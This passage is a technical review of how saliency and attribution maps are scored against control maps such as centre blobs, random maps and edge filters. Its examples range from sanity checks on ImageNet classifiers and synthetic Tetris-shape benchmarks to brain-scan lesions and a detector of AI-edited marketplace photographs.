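Across all phrases, every attribution method at least doubles the control's score. But for targets smaller than a quarter of the image, CAM scores below the control and the plain gradient matches it. Both beat the control with five guesses, so their maps contain some useful information about small targets, but not enough to rank the right segment first.

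Contrastive excitation backprop loses 5 points on small targets, while CAM loses 15. CAM's coarse grid may be part of the reason, since ranking segments, unlike the pointing game, has no tolerance to compensate for it.

Attribution methods have less room to outperform a fixed map on medical images than on captions, because anatomy largely determines where disease can appear. This is probably why the average masks used by Arun and colleagues could match or beat most of the attribution methods they tested on chest X-rays.

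### Centre controls in video

A centre control can also be badly suited to its task. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on VideoMamba, a family of video classifiers that read a clip as one long sequence of patches. One of their tests uses COIN, a set of instructional videos with the start and end of each step marked. A map succeeds if its highest-scoring frame lies within the marked step. The ranges in the table cover three sizes of the model.

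| Map | Highest frame within the step (%) |
|---|---|
| Centre map | 7.3 |
| Random map | 44.3 to 52.0 |
| LayerCAM | 17.7 to 37.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 46.0 to 48.7 |
| MambaLRP | 47.0 to 50.3 |
| READ (their own method) | 53.3 to 59.3 |

The centre map's 7.3% cannot easily come from guessing the middle frame. About half of the random map's total value falls within the marked steps, so the steps cover about half of the frames on average. Any step longer than half the clip must include the middle frame, and shorter steps often would too.

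Ties are a more likely cause. If the control is the same blob in every frame, all frames score equally, and a program that returns the first maximum will always pick the opening frame. LayerCAM's results fit this explanation. On another dataset, it scored the first frame highest in 86.7% of clips, so its low scores here suggest that the opening frame of a COIN clip is rarely part of the step.

The random map is therefore the better control for this test, and integrated gradients and MambaLRP do not clearly beat it. READ beats it by 6 to 9 points with all three models. But the random map's score varies by almost 8 points between models, even though the map doesn't depend on the model, so READ's lead is only moderate evidence that it is better than a random map.

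A centre map is better suited to the spatial part of a video. Trędowicz and colleagues inserted and deleted regions of the picture, and scored faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. With the middle-sized model, the centre map scored between 0.009 and 0.101 on three datasets, while the random map scored about −0.03 on each. This suggests that the middle of the picture affected the classifier's output somewhat more than random regions did. The four attribution methods did much better. Their lowest score on any dataset was 0.205, about twice the centre map's highest.

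## Edge filters against attribution methods

An edge map changes with the image, so unlike a centre map it can mark an object near the border. It can also look very much like a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an edge detector's output with the maps of common attribution methods for an ImageNet classifier, and found some of them strikingly similar. They then tested in two ways whether a map depends on anything the model has learned.

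### Randomising the weights and the labels

The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot. Adebayo and colleagues did this in stages, from the output layer to the layers nearest the image, and also one layer at a time.

The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

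The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed when the weights became random. Their maps were also the most similar to the edge detector's output.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute values still ranked the pixels similarly. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

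The tests show that a map's convincing appearance is no evidence that it depends on the model. Two of the methods passed, so the tests do not show that every attribution method is an edge filter. But passing proves little, because a map of noise that changed with the weights would also pass. Adebayo and colleagues present their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

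Localisation scores can also fail to separate methods that pass these tests from methods that don't. In Fong and colleagues' pointing game on PASCAL with VGG-16, guided backpropagation scored within half a point of the plain gradient, even though it fails the weight test and the plain gradient passes both tests.

A method's settings can also affect the outcome. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) computed integrated gradients from a black and a white baseline together instead of a black one alone. The resulting map looked random for a network trained on random labels and marked the digit for a properly trained one. They count this as a pass, judging the maps by eye.

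### Why contours survive

Integrated gradients and some versions of LRP roughly multiply the gradient by the image. Adebayo and colleagues found that the image can dominate this product, especially when most of its pixels are zero.

Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black, with value 0, and we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients. Both resulting maps are zero at every black pixel and almost never zero elsewhere. The rank correlation between their absolute values is about 0.98. If we keep the signs, the expected correlation is zero, because a random gradient is as likely to be negative as positive. The shape of the image can therefore raise a localisation score computed from absolute values, even when the gradients are noise.

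Guided backpropagation keeps contours for a different reason. If $f^l$ is the activation of a unit and $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, the method passes down

$$R^l=\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^l>0]\;R^{l+1}$$

The ordinary gradient uses only the second condition, that the unit was active. The first condition discards every negative signal. The choice of class enters at the top of the network and reaches the lower layers as a mixture of positive and negative signals. Without the negative ones, much of the difference between classes disappears, and the map depends mainly on which units were active. In the early layers, many of those units respond to edges. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation and deconvolution seem to partly reconstruct the input image.

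Even the plain gradient can act as an edge detector in a simple untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Let $w_o$ be the filter's weight at offset $o$ from its centre, and let $a_q$ be 1 if the unit at position $q$ is active and 0 if it is not. The gradient at pixel $p$ is then a sum over the nine offsets:

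$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p}=\sum_{o}w_o\,a_{p+o}$$

In a uniform area, all units have the same state, so all pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge, some units switch off.

The effect appears in a single row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, where each unit subtracts the pixel on its left from the pixel on its right. The two units beside the drop give −1 and switch off, while the others give 0, which counts as active here. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 1 at the two pixels before the drop, −1 at the two after it, and 0 everywhere else. Its absolute value is an edge map, produced without any training.

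Choe and colleagues combined guided backpropagation with integrated gradients, which averages maps over dimmed copies of the image. On OpenImages, the averaging raised the plain gradient's pixel average precision by 2.7 points but guided backpropagation's by only 0.4, and using more copies did not help. They conjecture that guided backpropagation, too, highlights only edges. Dimming an image leaves its edges in place, so every copy would produce the same map.

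The conjecture fits the results for VGG and ResNet-50, where averaging lowered the score by 0.7 and 1.0 points, but not for Inception, where averaging raised it by 2.9 points. The conjecture is also incomplete, because in a network built only from ReLU layers without bias terms, dimming would not change the plain gradient either.

### A watermark with inverted colours

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) helped to separate the effect of edges from the effect of multiplying by the image. They trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs with a translucent watermark on either 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, half of each, or none. They then divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image.

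With five attribution methods, this ratio was about 1 for photographs without the watermark and about 2 for the same photographs with it, regardless of how the classifier was trained. The Laplace filter gave similar results.

The watermark is bright and has sharp edges, so the researchers repeated the experiment with dark pixels stored as high values and bright ones as low values. This keeps every edge equally strong but gives the watermark low values. Deconvolution, which passes back only positive signals, still gave the watermark extra importance. Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients, and LRP-ε now gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it, so these two methods seem to depend more on pixel values than on edges.

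In the original experiment, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue to the class or spread evenly between the classes explained only 2% to 3%. *Feature salience* concludes that visible structure in the test image influences these maps far more than what the model has learned does.

The maps still depended on training to some extent. They gave the watermark the most importance for classifiers trained without it. This may be partly correct, because the watermark did affect those classifiers' output. Their classification score, where 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.898 on clean photographs to 0.871 when half of the photographs carried the watermark.

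### The XAI-TRIS benchmark

In photographs, nobody knows exactly which pixels a classifier should use. In the XAI-TRIS benchmark, Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by building images of 64 by 64 pixels from a background and one or two shapes made of four blocks, like Tetris pieces. Only the shapes carry information about the class, so their pixels form the target mask. Except in the multiplicative task, each image is a weighted sum:

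$$\text{image}=\alpha\cdot\text{shape}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{background}$$

The backgrounds are independent noise at every pixel, noise smoothed so that nearby pixels are correlated, or greyscale ImageNet photographs. Combining these three backgrounds with four tasks gives 12 datasets of 40,000 images each. The table lists the tasks with the weight $\alpha$ used for the smoothed background.

| Task | What separates the classes | $\alpha$, smoothed background |
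|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right | 0.02 |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, which scale the background instead of adding to it | 0.04 |
| Rigid | A T or an L at a random position and rotation | 0.375 |
| XOR | Both shapes appear, with equal signs in one class and opposite signs in the other | 0.1 |

A linear model can solve only the first task. The researchers also trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional network on all four, choosing $\alpha$ so that average test accuracy was at least 80%. They scored maps only for images that the models classified correctly.

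The sixteen attribution methods included the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, LRP, LIME and several versions of SHAP. The four controls were the Sobel and Laplace filters, uniform noise and the image itself.

Two of the three scores are relevance rank accuracy and relevance mass, computed from absolute values. The third uses the earth mover's distance. It treats the map as a pile of earth and finds the least total work $OT$, amount times distance, needed to move the pile onto the target mask $T$. With $\delta_{\max}$ as the largest distance between two pixels, the score for a map $s$ is

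$$1-\frac{OT(s,T)}{\delta_{\max}}$$

A near miss therefore costs less than a distant one, which is not true of pixel AP or relevance mass.

On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter outperformed nearly all the attribution methods in the rigid and XOR tasks. The controls matched some methods in some other settings. No attribution method was best in every setting. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed to ignore irrelevant signals, did best in the XOR task, where both shapes are always in the same place, but did worse when the shape moved.

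In an illustration of four kinds of map, the one that marked only the shape's outline had the worst earth mover's score, so the scoring did not obviously favour edge filters.

The images, however, suit the Laplace filter very well. Its response grows with contrast and shrinks with the square of the distance over which brightness changes. The researchers smoothed the background with a standard deviation of 10 pixels and the shapes with one of 1.5, so at equal contrast the shapes' edges would give a response roughly 44 times as strong as the background's. With independent noise, the filter loses this advantage because brightness changes abruptly everywhere.

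The filter's two wins also came in the tasks with the largest $\alpha$ for that background. Clark and colleagues advise treating the rigid results with caution because the shapes stand out more than objects usually do in realistic problems. In the linear task, the target mask puts the filter at a disadvantage because it covers the positions of both shapes, and the filter cannot mark a shape that is absent. The mask includes both positions because a missing T is as informative as a visible L.

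### Suppressor variables

Attribution methods usually scored worse on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues explain this by suppressor variables, which have no statistical relation to the answer but help a model cancel noise in another variable. In a photograph, part of the background might show how bright the scene is, which would let a classifier correct the object's brightness.

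*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes the simplest case with two variables. The first is signal plus noise, $x_1=s+d$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2=d$. Suppose $s$ is 1 or −1, the class is the sign of $s$, and $d$ is −2, 0 or 2, with all six combinations equally likely.

| Signal $s$ | Noise $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ |
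|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Each value of $x_2$ occurs equally often in both classes, so a model that uses only $x_2$ gets 50% right. A model that uses only $x_1$ gets 67%, since the values 1 and −1 could come from either class. A model that subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ is right every time. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the plain gradient marks both variables as equally important.

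In a smoothed XAI-TRIS image, background pixels next to a shape serve the same role as $x_2$. They resemble the background hidden under the shape, so a model can use them to subtract that background. A map that marks these pixels scores lower because they lie outside the target mask.

Whether that is an error depends on the purpose of the map. Changing $x_2$ changes the model's output, so a faithful map should mark it. Clark and colleagues require that an important feature be statistically related to the answer, which makes sense for someone who wants to learn which pixels indicate a disease. Under their definition, an edge filter can beat a map that describes the model correctly, because the filter never uses the model and so cannot reflect the model's use of suppressors.

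### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues designed a method, PatternLocal, to remove suppressors from maps. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around one image, such as the one LIME fits. It then looks at training images similar to that image and measures how each feature varies together with the approximation's output $\tilde y$:

$$a_i=\frac{\text{Cov}(x_i,\tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y)+\lambda}$$

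The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few similar images. In the two-variable example, $\tilde y=x_1-x_2=s$. The signal varies together with $x_1$ but not with $x_2$, so with $\lambda=0$ the new weights are 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1.

The evaluation of PatternLocal used the linear, rigid and XOR tasks from XAI-TRIS, with independent and smoothed noise. Methods with adjustable settings were tuned in up to 200 trials on validation images, and the settings with the best earth mover's distance were kept. Computing this distance required the true masks. The Sobel and Laplace filters had no settings to tune.

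PatternLocal is built to deal with suppressors and was tuned on the correct answers. With the fully connected network, it beat the two edge filters, LIME and the other attribution methods in the XOR task and in the rigid task with independent noise. In the rigid task with smoothed noise, where the shapes had clean outlines on a smooth background, it did much better than the other attribution methods but no better than the filters.

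### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Brain scans are a harder setting for edge filters because the skull and the folds of the brain have strong edges of their own. *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* (Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) adds three to five artificial lesions to each scan slice from 1,007 healthy adults. The lesions in a slice are either all round or all irregular, and the classifier has to tell which. Because the lesions are artificial, their exact pixels are known.

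They scored seven attribution methods by relevance rank accuracy, with the Sobel and Laplace filters and an untrained network as controls. The untrained network adds a randomisation test to the scoring, since its maps reflect the architecture without any training. Scores for individual slices ranged from very good to very poor, even though most of the trained models were over 90% accurate.

Gjølbye and colleagues used smaller versions of these scans to compare PatternLocal with the filters. PatternLocal and LIME worked on superpixels. The table gives results for complete maps and for only the parts of each map above 0.9 on a scale where the highest value is 1. A lower earth mover's distance is better. The paper reports the share of a map's mass outside the lesions, converted here to relevance mass.

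| Map | Distance, complete | Relevance mass, complete (%) | Distance, above 0.9 | Relevance mass, above 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 3.1 | 0.102 | 17.3 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 2.9 | 0.196 | 2.4 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 4.4 | 0.185 | 0.0 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 5.0 | 0.276 | 0.0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 19.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.124 | 6.7 | 0.167 | 19.7 |
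| DeepLift | 0.103 | 10.3 | 0.171 | 43.1 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 10.2 | 0.158 | 44.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 10.6 | 0.166 | 46.2 |

On complete maps, both filters score better than PatternLocal and LIME but worse than every gradient-based method. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that many low values spread over whole superpixels inflate the error of PatternLocal and LIME, and they consider the cut at 0.9 more realistic. After the cut, PatternLocal has the lowest distance by a wide margin, but all five gradient-based methods have a higher relevance mass. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods" is therefore too strong for the brain scans.

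The filters' zeros also imply that the Sobel filter would score close to 0% in the pointing game on these scans, although it beats occlusion on photographs edited by AI. The cut always keeps a map's highest point, so if almost none of the remaining mass lies in a lesion, the highest point almost never does either. The lesions have soft boundaries, and the sharpest edges in a slice are probably those of the brain or skull.

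Another way to avoid conspicuous shapes is to choose a known part of the brain as the target. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) does this with about 45,000 scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Some of its prediction tasks are based on regions from a brain atlas, and it measures how much of each map's relevance mass falls inside the correct region. An edge filter should do poorly on these tasks because the correct region doesn't stand out from the others in the image.

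### Edges that matter to the classifier

A map that resembles an edge map can still accurately reflect the model. Kapishnikov and colleagues used an edge map as a control in a faithfulness test on ImageNet photographs. They restored a map's highest-ranked pixels to a blurred photograph, as in the insertion test, but measured the classifier's accuracy as the image regained detail. They measured detail by the image's compressed file size, because a few edge pixels can carry more information than a larger smooth patch.

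| Map | Area under the accuracy curve, ResNet-50 | Area under the accuracy curve, Inception |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI (their own method) | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| Edge map | 0.552 | 0.514 |
| Plain gradient | 0.532 | 0.543 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.527 | 0.576 |
| Random map | 0.473 | 0.401 |
| Gradient times input | 0.392 | 0.409 |

The edge map did better than the random map with both networks, so restoring edges helped the classifiers more than restoring random pixels. With ResNet-50 it also did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients with a black baseline, but with Inception it did worse than both. Grad-CAM and XRAI did far better than the edge map in every case.

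The edge map does well mainly when one object fills most of the photograph, since most of the edges then belong to that object. In a photograph of two dogs, it marked more of the background than of the dogs. It is also the same for every class, so it cannot separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph.

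## A full comparison on photographs edited by AI

Kuturin and colleagues tested all three kinds of control map alongside fifteen attribution methods on a single model. They scored every map in two ways, by altering the image and by comparing the map with a target mask, which marks the region that someone told an AI tool to change. This mask suits a detector of AI-made images better than a box around an object suits a classifier, because the edited region is at least where the AI-made pixels should be.

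### The detector and the edits

Kuturin and colleagues built their detector for online marketplaces, which approve refunds based on customers' photographs. They collected 169,751 real review photographs from one marketplace and made 16,776 fakes with ten image generators. The detector passes each photograph through a large pretrained transformer with fixed weights. A small network on top, the head, combines the transformer's features with 44 measurements of noise and spatial frequency to produce one score. The detector labels a photograph as AI-made if its score is positive.

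The edited photographs form a separate set of 368. OpenAI's gpt-image-2 inserted an object into 183 of them, and the tools Flux and Bria repainted a masked area in the other 185. The median edit covers 8.4% of the frame, and the largest covers 71%. The main comparison uses a random sample of 200 photographs, of which the detector flagged only 75. It may have missed the rest because the fakes in its training data were entirely generated images, not real photographs with one altered region.

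Nine of the attribution methods come from earlier papers. Kuturin and colleagues designed the other six, four of which are important for the results:

- Object region blurs one superpixel at a time and records how far the detector's score drops.
- Compact region looks for the smallest connected area whose removal has at least 80% of the largest effect it can find.
- Patch anomaly measures how far each patch's features lie from the average for the image. It does not use the detector's score.
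- Region ensemble combines the other three and fits the result to the superpixels.

### Scores against the edit masks

The table gives the main results for the 200 photographs.

| Map | Pointing game | Pixel AP | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge map | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.252 |
| Centre map | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.216 |
| Random map | 0.075 | 0.170 | 0.168 |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | 0.287 |
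| Raw attention | 0.475 | 0.387 | 0.280 |
| Object region | 0.445 | 0.424 | 0.266 |
| Region ensemble | 0.440 | 0.466 | 0.226 |
| Attention rollout | 0.420 | 0.360 | 0.195 |
| Patch anomaly | 0.405 | 0.326 | 0.191 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.197 | 0.226 |
| Compact region | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.268 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.180 | 0.207 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.084 |
| RISE (5 photographs) | 0.800 | 0.459 | 0.088 |

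In the pointing game, the edge map hit the edit in 130 photographs, occlusion in 121 and the centre map in 112. The edge map's lead of nine photographs over occlusion is weak evidence that it is better. A sign test uses only the photographs where one map hits and the other misses, and a lead of nine would be a clear difference only if there were at most 17 such photographs. There are probably more, because the two maps work so differently. Still, occlusion failed to beat a filter that never uses the detector.

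The region ensemble and the centre map score about the same on pixel AP, with 95% intervals of 0.425 to 0.506 and 0.420 to 0.504 respectively. Every other attribution method with maps for most of the photographs scores below the centre map.

Occlusion drops to 0.256 on pixel AP. Its highest point is usually inside the edit, but it ranks much of the rest of the edit below background pixels. It does best on relevance mass, where raw attention, compact region and object region also score above the edge map. The centre map's low relevance mass comes partly from the width of its blob, so the map is not a strong control for that score.

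Raw attention, attention rollout and patch anomaly depend only on the pretrained transformer, so they would produce the same maps whatever the head had learned about AI-made images. All three still have a higher pixel AP than occlusion, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which use the detector's score. A general-purpose transformer apparently picks out the edited regions fairly well by itself, perhaps because many of them contain a distinct object.

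### Why RISE's score rests on five photographs

RISE has the highest pointing score in the table, 0.800, but that score is based on the only five photographs where its map had any positive values. It hit in four of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 0.99.

The shortage comes from using RISE with a score that can be negative. Petsiuk and colleagues weight each random mask by the probability the model gives the masked image, which is never negative. Kuturin and colleagues weight it by the detector's raw score, which is negative whenever the detector favours "real". If every masked copy of a photograph scores between −5 and −2, each pixel's average also lies in that range, so the map has no positive values.

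This does not explain all the missing maps, since the detector flagged 75 of the photographs. The others may be missing because hiding parts of a flagged photograph often makes its score negative.

The deletion test needs only a ranking of the pixels, which a map of negative numbers still provides. All 200 of RISE's maps could therefore be included, and they performed well.

### Paired differences over 217 scenes

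The paired advantage, Kuturin and colleagues' term for the average difference between two methods' scores on the same photograph, can reveal a consistent lead even when the methods' intervals overlap. Suppose a control scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three photographs, and a method scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The scores vary a lot between photographs, but the method is ahead by 0.1 on each one.

Of the 368 photographs, 235 share a nearly identical background with at least one other, and the largest group has seven. If the centre map misses edits on the same table in seven photographs, that is much weaker evidence than seven misses in unrelated scenes. Each resampling therefore draws from the 217 scenes and uses the average difference within each scene.

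Resampling scenes instead of photographs widened the intervals by 4.8% to 63.7%, depending on the method and score, but didn't change the order of the methods. Only one difference stopped being clear. Compact region scored below the centre map on small edits, but the interval for that difference changed from [−0.147, −0.017] to [−0.150, +0.001], which includes zero.

The intervals for the main comparison of 200 photographs come from resampling photographs, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

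### Small and large edits

The region ensemble and the centre map tie overall, but one does better on small edits and the other on large edits. The next table divides all 368 photographs by the size of the edit and gives the ensemble's paired advantage over the centre map in pixel AP. These results come from an earlier version of the detector, described below.

| Share of the frame edited | Photographs | Scenes | Ensemble's advantage | 95% interval |
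|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 4 | 4 | −0.025 | −0.074 to +0.011 |
| 1% to 5% | 101 | 71 | +0.098 | +0.026 to +0.169 |
| 5% to 15% | 165 | 113 | −0.031 | −0.087 to +0.028 |
| 15% to 35% | 82 | 80 | −0.072 | −0.125 to −0.023 |
| Over 35% | 16 | 16 | −0.160 | −0.238 to −0.093 |

The ensemble clearly beats the centre map on edits that cover 1% to 5% of the frame and clearly loses to it on edits above 15%. The overall result depends on the mix of edit sizes in the collection. With more small edits, the ensemble would have scored higher overall than the centre map.

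Large edits favour the centre map because, like any large object, they almost always cover the middle of the frame. The centre map's pixel AP rises from 0.310 on edits of 1% to 5% to 0.884 on the largest. In one photograph with an object inserted away from the middle, it was only 0.08.

The later detector shows the same pattern on the sample of 200. The ensemble scored 0.336 on the 58 edits in the 1% to 5% group, against 0.290 for the centre map. On the eight largest edits, the ensemble scored 0.743 and the centre map 0.925.

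### Photographs the detector missed

A map that locates an edit is of limited use to a moderator if the detector judged the photograph real. The stricter average therefore scores photographs that the detector missed as zero, which lowers the region ensemble's pixel AP from 0.466 to 0.200 and the centre map's from 0.462 to 0.175.

These averages also make it possible to work out how the maps did on flagged and missed photographs separately. The detector flagged 75 of 200 photographs, so the average with zeros is 75/200 of the average for the flagged ones. For the ensemble, this gives

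$$\frac{0.200\times200}{75}=0.533$$

The average for the other 125 photographs follows by subtraction.

| Map | Pixel AP, 75 flagged | Pixel AP, 125 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Region ensemble | 0.533 | 0.426 |
| Centre map | 0.467 | 0.459 |
| Random map | 0.160 | 0.176 |

The random and centre maps score about the same on both groups, so the flagged edits were probably not much larger or more central than the missed ones. The ensemble scores about 0.11 higher on the flagged photographs, where it leads the centre map by 0.07. It trails the centre map by 0.03 on the others.

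One explanation is that the ensemble's maps improve when the detector reacts to the edit. Another is that some edits leave stronger traces, which makes them easier to detect and locate. Kuturin and colleagues provide relevant evidence, because they ran one version of the ensemble with both detectors. Its pixel AP was 0.471 with the earlier detector, which flagged 19 of the 368 photographs, and 0.486 with the later one, which flagged 142.

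If being flagged raised a photograph's score by 0.11, the later detector should have gained about 0.04 on average. It gained 0.015, but each of the two scores is uncertain by about ±0.035, so this comparison is too imprecise to distinguish between the explanations. It does show that a detector can become far better at detecting edits while the localisation score of its maps hardly changes.

### Maps stretched over the wrong area

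The code stretched the maps over the whole photograph instead of the square crop that the detector receives, which moved their peaks by different amounts. For an upright photograph 900 pixels wide and 1,200 high, the detector receives the middle 900 by 900 pixels, without the 150 pixels at each end. A peak at the top of the map belongs 150 pixels below the top of the photograph, but the code put it at the top edge. A peak a quarter of the way down the map moved up by 75 pixels, and a peak in the middle stayed where it was.

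This table shows the effect of correcting the error on all 368 photographs, with the earlier detector.

| Map | Pixel AP, stretched | Pixel AP, corrected | Pointing game, stretched | Pointing game, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region ensemble | 0.398 | 0.489 | 0.364 | 0.530 |
| Object region | 0.309 | 0.358 | 0.356 | 0.448 |
| Compact region | 0.264 | 0.322 | 0.234 | 0.377 |
| Centre map | 0.497 | 0.491 | 0.576 | 0.579 |
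| Edge map | 0.417 | 0.389 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Random map | 0.131 | 0.175 | 0.035 | 0.068 |

The error caused most of the centre map's early lead over the ensemble in pixel AP, because it moved the ensemble's peaks but not the centre map's peak.

The controls would not have exposed the mistake. The centre map's score hardly changed, and the random map's pixel AP of 0.131 looked normal because it was close to the 12.1% of the full photograph that the edits covered on average. Checking that controls score as expected is useful, but it does not show that the attribution maps are in the right place.

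The crop also cuts off part of the target in 98 of the 368 photographs. The corrected code scores only the part of the mask inside the crop given to the detector.

### Blurring what the maps highlight

Kuturin and colleagues also ran a deletion test. They blurred each image in stages, following the map's ranking, and averaged the drop in the detector's score over the stages. They then subtracted the average drop for the random map on the same image. A positive result means blurring in the map's order lowered the score more than blurring in random order.

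They ran the test on the 200 edited photographs and on 60 images that AI had generated completely.

| Map | Advantage over random, edited photographs | Advantage over random, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | 0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
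| Region ensemble | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) |
| Object region | 0.135 (0.105 to 0.170) | 0.037 (−0.013 to 0.076) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 (0.093 to 0.176) | 0.069 (0.045 to 0.096) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| Raw attention | 0.065 (0.032 to 0.103) | −0.032 (−0.073 to 0.004) |
| Centre map | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
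| LayerCAM | 0.025 (−0.007 to 0.074) | 0.015 (−0.005 to 0.036) |
| Edge map | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) |

Kuturin and colleagues report that 12 of 17 maps beat the random map on edited photographs and 8 of 17 did on generated images. The 17 are 15 attribution methods plus the centre and edge maps, which did not beat the random map on either set. On edited photographs, every attribution method except Grad-CAM and its two variants beat it.

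*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports a similar difference between Grad-CAM and attention rollout on another kind of image. Its deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's output, so lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.486 on a ResNet, against 0.498 for random order, and did slightly worse than random on a DenseNet. Attention rollout scored 0.221, against 0.480 for random order. Rollout needs a transformer, so the difference could come from the networks as much as from the methods, but Kuturin and colleagues found the same difference when they used both methods on a single transformer.

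The centre map does well against the mask but badly in the deletion test. Its pixel AP of 0.462 is far above occlusion's 0.256, but blurring the image in the centre map's order did not clearly lower the detector's score more than blurring it in random order. If the detector relied mainly on the edited pixels, the centre map should have done better than occlusion in the deletion test, because it ranks those pixels better. Kuturin and colleagues suggest that the evidence is spread over the whole frame, which would explain this result.

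On fully generated images, the centre map did worse than the random map: blurring the middle first lowered the detector's score less than blurring random places. This may reflect where the evidence lies, but the two maps also produce different patterns of blur. The centre map blurs a solid area that grows outwards, while the random map blurs scattered cells and leaves far more boundaries between sharp and blurred parts. A control that blurred a solid area at a random position would separate the effects of position and shape.

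Attention rollout came third on both kinds of image, even though it doesn't use the head. A map can therefore beat random order without containing anything the detector learned about AI-made images, as long as it marks places where the transformer gathers most of its information.

Among the 14 attribution methods other than RISE, those that located the edits better also tended to do better in the deletion test. Their ranking by deletion on edited photographs has a rank correlation of about 0.73 with their ranking in the pointing game and 0.65 with their ranking by pixel AP. Kuturin and colleagues write that the deletion results follow none of the localisation rankings, which is too strong for the attribution methods. The centre and edge maps do not fit the pattern, because they locate the edits well without using the detector.

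Integrated gradients passed the deletion test on both kinds of image but did badly on a separate test of infidelity, which used 184 images. Infidelity is the gap between the score change a map predicts when someone alters the image and the actual change. Integrated gradients had an infidelity of 3.31 and Grad-CAM 2.14, while the controls had about 1.1 to 1.2. Adding slight noise to an image almost completely reordered the pixels of the gradient-based maps.

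### The choice of blur

The deletion test may favour methods based on blur. Occlusion and object region find important places by blurring them and measuring the change in score, and the test then blurs those same places. Both methods should predict the effects of blur well, even if they predict the effects of other changes poorly.

Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blur in their deletion test because a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail of a small blurred region from its surroundings. A detector of AI-made images probably relies more on fine texture, which blur removes, so this objection may be weaker here.

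With the earlier detector, Kuturin and colleagues also tried replacing regions with their average colour instead of blurring them. Object region's advantage over the random map changed from −0.755 under blur to +2.359, and the ensemble's from −0.835 to +1.798. All four intervals included zero. A few photographs produced most of object region's gain, since it beat the random map on only 53 of the 120 photographs in that run. They did not test average colour with the later detector, so the table's ranking is established only for blur.

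Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EviDet*, leave the pixels unaltered, which avoids unnatural blurred or blank patches in the image. Their detector of fake and edited images computes its own evidence map, and during training they suppress the internal features of the patches that the map marks. The detector's confidence that the image is fake should then fall. But this method works for a detector designed around such a map, while Kuturin and colleagues wanted to explain a detector that was already finished.

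### A detector that missed almost every edit

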